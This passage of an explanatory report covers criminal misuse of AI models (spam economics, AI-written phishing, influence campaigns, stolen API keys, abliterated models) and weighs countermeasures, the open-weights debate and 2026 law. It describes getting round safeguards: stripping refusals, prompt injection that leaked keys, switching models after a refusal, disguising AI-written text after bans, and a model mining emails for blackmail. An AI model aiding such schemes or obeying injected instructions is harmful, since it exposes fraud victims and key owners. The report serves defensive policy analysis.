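| Only one message in 25 arrives | $200 | $220 | −$20 |

This sender would save only $20 if writing the messages were free, but would lose $500 if either delivery or response fell by half. Defenders can reduce delivery with filters and blocklists, and can reduce response by warning recipients or removing the advertised website.

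The formula leaves out fixed costs such as programmers' time. It also treats the terms as independent, though they aren't quite. A better message may get more responses, and a larger mailing may get the sender blocked sooner.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured most of these terms from inside Storm, a working botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The researchers ran some of the machines that relayed the operators' instructions to the computers sending spam. They changed the instructions so that links in the emails led to harmless copies of the advertised websites, including an online pharmacy that recorded attempted purchases and then showed an error page.

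Over 26 days, the infected computers tried to send 347.6 million of these pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them, but far fewer reached an inbox. In the researchers' Gmail test accounts, for example, only about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy emails did. The emails produced 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million emails. Anecdotal reports at the time put the price of hiring someone to send spam at just under $80 per million emails, about ten times as much.

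The spammers probably also had to give about half of each sale to the business that ran the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues calculate that paying someone else to send the spam would have been profitable only at a twentieth of the actual price. Since the campaign kept going, they suspect Storm's operators were sending the spam for themselves. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign may have brought in around $7,000 a day.

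Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 purchases is a small sample. Filters and prices have also changed since 2008. They discuss the costs of web addresses, hosting, distribution and the programmers who maintained the botnet, and these kinds of cost are more informative than the exact rates. They do not mention the cost of writing the emails, which Storm's software assembled from templates.

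The response rate also depended heavily on what the email offered. In another campaign, the emails invited people to download software for viewing an electronic postcard. Per email sent, recipients ran the researchers' harmless substitute about 47 times as often as they tried to buy from the pharmacy. The real download would have added their computers to the Storm botnet, which used spam to replace the machines that sent it.

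### When writing costs more than sending

*Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li et al., 2023) estimated that a model could write a personalised scam email for $0.0064 to $0.016. It put the human cost at about $0.10, based on a call-centre worker who earns $1.80 an hour and spends three minutes and 20 seconds on each conversation. A second method gave a human cost of $0.15 to $0.45.

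The lower model estimate uses a published price and implies an email of 320 tokens. The higher estimate is hard to reproduce. It assumes $0.0003 per token, so a 320-token email would cost nearly ten cents, about the same as the cheapest human-written email. The case that models were already much cheaper in early 2023 therefore depends mostly on the lower figure. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) supports that figure with an estimate of one cent per personalised email, or $10 for a thousand.

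The models in the more recent German university experiment cost about three cents per email. That is more than Kang and colleagues estimated, but it also covers researching each recipient.

Writing each email individually is expensive for bulk spam. At $0.0064 each, a million emails would cost $6,400, which is 80 times the price of sending a million emails in 2008 and about 800 times what a million of Storm's pharmacy emails earned. The writing cost per email is nearly zero only if the sender uses each text many times, as spammers with templates already did.

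Models therefore make more difference to targeted fraud, where each message needs its own text and human labour used to be the main constraint. The human expert in the German experiment spent seven minutes on each email, which even at $1.80 an hour would cost 21 cents, seven times as much as an email from the models. The expert's higher click rate narrows the gap to about 87 cents per click for the human and 30 cents for the models, not counting emails lost to spam filters.

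### Inputs that are harder to generate

Spammers need internet addresses that mail servers will accept messages from. Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported their results to Kanich and colleagues, 81% appeared on a widely used blocklist. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions to send spam, and half of the rest appeared within an hour and a half. At most mail services, delivery rates fell once a computer's address was on the list, although some services seemed to ignore it.

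A sender's reputation can matter as much as the address. Mail services track who has sent them spam, so even a perfectly written email from a known spammer may go straight to the junk folder. A new sender has no record to rely on, and complaints about a large mailing can quickly ruin its reputation.

Social media accounts are easy to open but harder to keep, and those with an established audience are the hardest to replace. Someone who loses an account as popular as the top Instagram account in CyberWell's collection can generate new videos the same day but has to rebuild the audience. Opening accounts in bulk also leaves traces. In the free-trial fraud that Okta observed, each internet address averaged over 400 sign-up attempts.

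Fraudulent websites need an account with an advertising network. The operators of the TV-box scheme used shell companies and false identities to get one. A network can close their account or withhold the money, and they cannot recover either by generating more articles.

Most schemes also need a way to receive payment. Storm's spammers apparently relied on a pharmacy business to take orders and gave it about half of their revenue. They needed the advertised site to stay online too. Most visits came within a day of the email, but about one in ten came between a week and a month later, so an early takedown would have lost them some sales.

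A compromised model supplies none of these things, however cheap or compliant it is. Stealing access to a model may still help indirectly, because malware that collects API keys can also collect email and social media logins, which help spread the output.

### Conversational bots in influence campaigns

An influence campaign tries to shape public opinion, often while hiding who is behind it. Mitchell reports that in September 2026 Google said it had not seen interactive AI bots deployed successfully in a live influence campaign, although models could in principle run thousands of fake people who argue with real ones. Google had seen campaigns become more productive at translation, writing and inventing personas.

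Google Threat Intelligence Group's earlier reports were similar. In February, it had not seen influence campaigns achieve any breakthrough with AI. In May, it described campaigns using models to draft articles and produce other material, but had not found that material in circulation. The May report does include a pro-Russian campaign that added what was probably a cloned voice of a real journalist to part of a genuine news video. Generated material can therefore reach the public through these campaigns, but this example was a video, which doesn't require answering questions.

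Google may have missed some bots, since the best ones would be the hardest to recognise. Most of the GPT-4chan bots went largely unnoticed in 2022, and current models are far better. The dating apps that Anthropic investigated are stronger evidence that such bots can work, because their personas conversed with tens of thousands of people. Google's remark is about influence campaigns, so it does not conflict with this fraud case.

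The bots in both of these cases could reach an audience more easily than a propagandist could on most social networks. People can post on 4chan without an account, and the dating studio could create unlimited profiles on its own apps. A propagandist on Facebook or X has to keep fake accounts open on a service that is trying to close them. This suggests that distribution limits conversational bots more than the quality of their conversation does, although Google did not give a reason.

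The September remark may soon be out of date. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly using groups of autonomous AI agents, and judged that this activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

Content that reaches people may also fail to persuade them. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but it is still unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion.

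### Ways around the limits

Tailoring a message to its recipient can raise the response rate. This effect has the best experimental support, since personalised emails got more clicks than generic ones in the German study. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI phishing could make more than $300 an hour in some scenarios, whereas traditional phishing often loses money. Their estimate depends on assumptions about how many of the people who clicked would lose money, and how much.

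Models could also help attackers make more money from each victim. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had a model search the Enron emails, a public collection from a bankrupt energy company, for blackmail material. Without human help, it found evidence of an executive's affair with another employee. Searching a stolen mailbox that thoroughly used to take a person a long time. The demonstration used old data, though, and the researchers acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely.

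Scams also take labor after somebody replies. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that experiments on phishing clicks miss the real risk, which is that one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, in any language. The dating apps partly support this. Claude did work that would otherwise have required a large staff, but the studio still paid people to help convince suspicious users.

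Agents might also make accounts less scarce by opening them automatically, but the evidence so far mostly concerns accounts with AI companies. In its May report, Google described a group linked to China that tried to use a publicly available program to register for paid AI services and cancel immediately. This tactic could make content cheaper to produce and make it harder for AI companies to ban the people producing it. It would not provide an agreement with an advertising network or social media accounts that already have followers. The program also seems to have been an ordinary script that did not need an AI agent to run it.

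Automatically varying each message can weaken filters that look for repeated text, but spammers could do this long before language models. In 2008, Storm's software made every email different by filling its templates with random details. A model can vary the whole message, as AkiraBot's did, but it is hard to say how much of that bot's success was due to the text. Defenders can also block the advertised web address, even if the surrounding text changes.

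Some campaigns use another outlet's audience instead of building their own. A publication that accepts an article from a fake journalist gives the campaign both readers and credibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a think tank to spread their messages. The Iranian operation planted articles and posted comments in bulk.

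Chatbots could also spread a campaign's claims and lend them credibility, without the campaign having to deceive an editor. In October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from it. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a network of fake local news sites in 14 US states that researchers believe was built to influence chatbots' answers about candidates.

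These sites could matter even if hardly anyone visits them, because chatbots can repeat their claims to users. The Talarico case shows that AI tools sometimes repeat planted falsehoods, but it doesn't show how many people saw those answers or believed them. The public evidence about the local news network is stronger on what its operators were trying to do than on whether they succeeded.

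## What can developers, platforms and governments do about it?

Each countermeasure works against only some kinds of misuse. For example, an AI company can cancel a stolen API key in seconds, but it has no control over a model running on an attacker's own computer.

| Measure | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | Misuse of hosted models | Downloaded models |
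| Key scanning, spending limits and revocation | Stolen keys | Attackers with their own accounts, and downloaded models |
| Limits on what an AI assistant may open or send | Prompt injection | Attackers who use a model directly |
| Removal from hosting sites | Uncensored models that people have yet to download | Copies people already have |
| Refusals that are harder to remove | Future open-weight models | Models already released |
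| Spam filters, security software and advertising networks' checks | Output from any model | Output they fail to recognise |

### What monitoring and bans have achieved

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI says its models consistently refused openly malicious requests. The people it banned mostly asked for things that could be innocent, such as translations, website text or ordinary code, and probably put them to harmful use elsewhere. OpenAI therefore looks at patterns in a user's behavior over time as well as single requests.

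OpenAI can rarely follow the output after that. For example, it banned Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled a known hacking campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea, but found no evidence that its models had written the campaign's malware. One scam was easier to trace because the scammers happened to text an OpenAI investigator.

Banned users often come back. OpenAI found that large scam centres typically start again after a ban with slightly different habits. Some asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing. A Russian propaganda operation called Stop News returned after OpenAI exposed it in 2024. It used ChatGPT to write video scripts and scene descriptions, and apparently entered the descriptions into another company's video generator.

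A ban by one company does little to stop an attacker who already uses several models. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. After Anthropic published a report on one influence operation, OpenAI recognised the people behind it as a group it had disrupted the year before.

The bans may have limited Stop News even though the operation returned. A French government agency found that it used far fewer generated images after OpenAI and Meta reported on it. Its audience also remained small. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views. But many propaganda operations fail to find an audience even when nobody bans them, so it is hard to know how much the bans contributed.

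Threat reports describe the misuse that a company caught, so they can't show how much it missed. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams "millions of times a month", up to three times as often as others use it for scams. If OpenAI counted both in the same way, two million checks a month would imply at least 670,000 uses by scammers. A single scam centre could account for many of those, so a small number of networks might be responsible. The figure still suggests that scammers use ChatGPT a great deal, and OpenAI's count of disrupted networks doesn't show what fraction of that use it stops.

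Anthropic says that none of the misuse in its September 2026 report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case in which someone copied a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. It says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks. Those safeguards may well have helped, but attackers may also have had less access to these models, or have used them without Anthropic noticing.

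A company could better estimate its detection rate by hiring testers to imitate criminals and counting how many its monitoring catches. This would miss tactics the testers had not thought of, but it would still be more informative than a list of successful investigations.

### Protecting keys

Monitoring can also catch a thief using somebody else's key, but banning the account would punish its owner. It makes more sense to cancel the key and warn the owner, who can create another key and keep the account. Telling the thief from the owner is difficult, particularly if the thief rotates among many keys, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's report did.

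The cost of a theft depends on how fast the thief can spend and how long the key works. In the worst case Sysdig calculated, a stolen account would cost its owner $46,080 a day. The suspected members of ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, which would cost nearly $968,000 at that rate. If the provider cancelled the key after an hour, the loss would be $1,920. A hard spending limit of $500 would cap the loss at that amount, however long the theft lasted.

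A hard limit can also harm the key's owner, because a thief who reaches it cuts off the owner too, and the owner's product may stop working. This may be one reason companies often prefer to send a warning. A separate limit for each key would reduce the problem, since a stolen test key could then reach its limit without affecting the key that serves customers.

Scanning can find exposed keys before anyone runs up a bill with them. GitHub, for example, searches public code for keys and alerts the companies that issued them. Many keys are in phone apps instead, where fewer people look for them on the owners' behalf. According to Anthropic, a thief searched 1.8 million Android apps using ten rented cloud machines. An app store or a large AI company could presumably afford to run the same search and warn the developers.

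Scanning does not help if malware copies a key from the owner's computer, because the key may never appear in public. Replacing the key may not help either, because the malware may copy the new one. None of these measures affects resellers who open thousands of accounts to collect free credits. A provider has to stop them when they sign up or pay, by checking identities or offering fewer free credits.

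Prompt injection needs different precautions. A criminal who took over an AI company's automated testing system obtained keys to several providers' models because the system had access to them. Developers cannot fully prevent prompt injection, but the owner of an assistant can limit the damage by withholding credentials the assistant doesn't need and requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### What hosting sites remove

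Monitoring and key protection have no effect once someone is running an uncensored model privately. Sites such as Hugging Face can only make these models harder to find.

Hugging Face's rules already cover some of these uses. The clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". Hugging Face can remove the content or suspend the account. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their content to make child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material, but this requirement does not mention malware or fraud.

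The ban on hacking tools depends on what a model was designed for. An abliterated model will help with malware, but also with violent fiction or a blunt medical question, so its purpose is often clear only from how its maker advertises it. The model Hugging Face took down in October 2026 had "offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker found that its maker was still offering other abliterated models on the site a month later, one of them to anyone who accepted certain conditions. Another maker advertised a model as built for offensive hacking and claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left others.

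When Lin and colleagues studied Hugging Face in 2025, the site did not look for uncensored models itself and acted only when users reported them. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion. This may put off people who don't want to argue with the model's maker.

Little seems to have changed since then. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, recorded no change to the policy up to its last capture on 21 October 2026, when the text was still dated April 2025. Outside pressure sometimes works. After a journalist sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes, the company removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It was much more consistent with the five models that attacked their own users, disabling all of them within days.

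Hugging Face could probably find most uncensored models, but deciding which of them to allow would be harder. At ten minutes per model, the minimum that Lin and colleagues allowed, one machine could install the 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or abliterated in 45 days, and 45 machines could do it in a day. Testing them would take longer, and the largest models need expensive hardware, but most of the work could be automated.

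Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the applications that people can use on its site without downloading a model. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit of popular image-editing Spaces by the non-profit AI Forensics, found evidence that only 3% of them moderated their output. AI Forensics then built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to generate sexual images of people without their consent. The audit did not cover malware or spam, but it shows that Hugging Face was doing little to moderate Spaces, even though it could have filtered their output.

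Removing a model from one site may just move it to another. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of their 11,598 uncensored models, or 33%, on at least one of five other hosting sites. When they reported this to the sites, two promised improvements. One of these, OpenCSG, had 2,473 of the models, and the other, WiseModel, had one. Users also resist removals. When the hosting site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced that it would ban models of real people, its users organised to copy them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reports. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free abliteration program, told NPR he is already preparing to keep it available if platforms take down abliterated models.

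Removing a compromised model can still keep it from people who would not look for it elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering stripped models to everyone.

GitHub, where Weidmann publishes his program, openly allows software that both attackers and defenders can use. It says that sharing malware and exploits for research benefits security overall, and it reserves restrictions for rare cases of very widespread abuse. It is stricter about AI projects designed to produce child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub decides whether a project breaks that rule based partly on how the project is configured and marketed. Abliteration software is hard to place under these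 rules because it doesn't produce content itself.

In September 2026, the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would remain open to every model builder. This promise does not settle what the site will do about models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests.

### The argument over releasing weights

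The surest way to keep people from removing a model's safeguards is not to release its weights. Critics of open release start from the point that a developer cannot recall copies of the weights, and hardly anyone disputes this.

Critics also argue that refusals are too easy to remove to count as protection. The tests of 21 open-weight models support this, although those models were small. Adam Hadley, who directs the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that abliteration is less predictable on the largest models and can make them less capable. But researchers have removed refusals from a model with a trillion weights, so size does not seem to prevent removal.

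Despite these two points, open release may cause little additional harm. Criminals who couldn't get an uncensored model could use a stolen account, jailbreak a hosted model or write the material themselves. Only the harm they couldn't have done otherwise matters for this argument.

Uncensored models probably add very little to spam and advertising fraud, since ordinary models will write a sales pitch or a slideshow. They are more likely to make a difference to malware and explicit incitement. One example is the attacker in Talos's records who switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, but few other cases are public. Open-weight models also offer criminals privacy, even with their refusals intact.

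Defenders of open weights are right that the extra harm is unproven for most kinds of output, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Investigators learn about the misuse of hosted models largely from developers' records. Nobody has such records for a model on a private server, so there would be little evidence even if misuse were common.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure directly how much models add to what a competent person could find in a similar time by searching the web. It asked 27 models for help with terrorism. On chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of them gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results. A similar comparison for malware or fraud would be more informative about the harms that criminals cause most often.

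The benefits of open models are less controversial. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, researchers can study how it works, and a start-up can adapt it without paying for the original training. Hadley agrees with much of this and says the future of AI probably depends on open weights.

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from July 2026, is the most prominent recent defence of open weights. It began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and had 235 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, when Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

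The letter's signatories say that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because attackers can break into or misuse these models, which can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They believe that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models makes those risks worse (summarised by 杨 in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, compares open weights to the open-source software behind much of the internet and warns against "premature restrictions" (Fortune, 2026).

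The signatories are right that closed models are not inherently safe. People trade stolen keys to them, and spies have used an intact version of Claude. But a developer that discovers a problem with a closed model can fix it for everyone, and the letter's argument would be stronger if the same were true of open models.

Weidmann makes a more political case, telling NPR that if powerful people have unrestricted models and nobody else does, this will "lock in power structures forever". On this view, making refusals impossible to remove would make matters worse.

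Companies on both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out the computers, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. A company can also support open release and still worry about what people do with the models. The security company CrowdStrike was among the letter's original signatories, but in November its chief executive, George Kurtz, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic".

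### Hadley's proposals

In July 2026, Hadley proposed that developers try to remove their own models' refusals before releasing the weights, and publish the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, Hadley thinks it may be right to restrict the release or not release the model at all.

Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test. OpenAI had come fairly close in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b. It retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. OpenAI was measuring what the model could do without its refusals, and did not claim that they were hard to remove. Measuring capabilities may be more useful, because a model that lacks dangerous ones stays harmless even after someone removes its refusals.

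Resistance to tampering also has limited value if a model's refusals don't work in the first place. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shortly before its developer released the weights. On average, it completed 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, so an attacker might not need to remove them.

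Hadley also wants duties for the companies between a model's developer and its users, including the sites that host the files and the companies that rent out computing. A firm that runs stripped models for customers should check who they are, in proportion to the risk. This could work best for the most capable models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer, so most people who wanted a stripped version would have to rent one.

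A rental company in a permissive country could ignore these duties, as Hadley acknowledges. State-backed groups could also buy their own servers. But a criminal who has to use an obscure foreign service loses some of the convenience and privacy of running a model at home, and the service might keep records that investigators could obtain.

Hadley's organisation produces the kind of safety test the proposals call for, so it would benefit if governments adopted those proposals. The signatories of the July letter would probably object to a ban on release, but publishing a test would not restrict anybody. The two sides disagree more about what should happen after a model fails a test.

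### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document how they built a model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Free open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk.

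Developers of those models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to start fining developers in August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which covers four risks, including hacking, but not ordinary spam or advertising fraud.

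These duties mostly don't apply to people who remove models' safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and abliteration uses far less.

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting sites to let people report illegal content. Sites can become liable if they know about such content and leave it up, but they do not have to monitor everything users upload. Hugging Face's reliance on reports therefore fits the legal minimum. Reports are of limited use against abliterated models, because no EU law makes a model illegal just for lacking refusals.

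The United States relies more on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system by 1 August for reviewing models before release. They must also develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order could give officials an earlier warning about a dangerous model, but a voluntary review does not let them stop its release. Hadley wants governments to measure separately what a model is willing to do, but the order focuses on capabilities.

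In late April, House lawmakers attended a demonstration of abliterated models by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre. One of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that such software was readily available on "kind of the black market", but NPR points out that people get it from Hugging Face and GitHub.

Most of the harmful acts were illegal long before generative models existed. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers breaking into computers and can apply to using a stolen key, as Microsoft argues in its lawsuit over Storm-2139. Fraud laws apply to a fake invoice or a fake audience whether or not someone used a model to create it. Spam is more complicated, because US law allows unsolicited commercial email, including email written by a model, if the sender is honest about its origin and lets recipients opt out.

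Developers can also set conditions in a model's licence, but people often ignore them. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 websites they identified made commercial use of uncensored models whose licences did not allow it.

Criminal law is difficult to enforce when suspects live in several countries. In 2018, US prosecutors charged eight people over the advertising fraud 3ve and a related scheme. When the charges became public, police in Malaysia, Bulgaria and Estonia had arrested three of them, and the other five were still at large.
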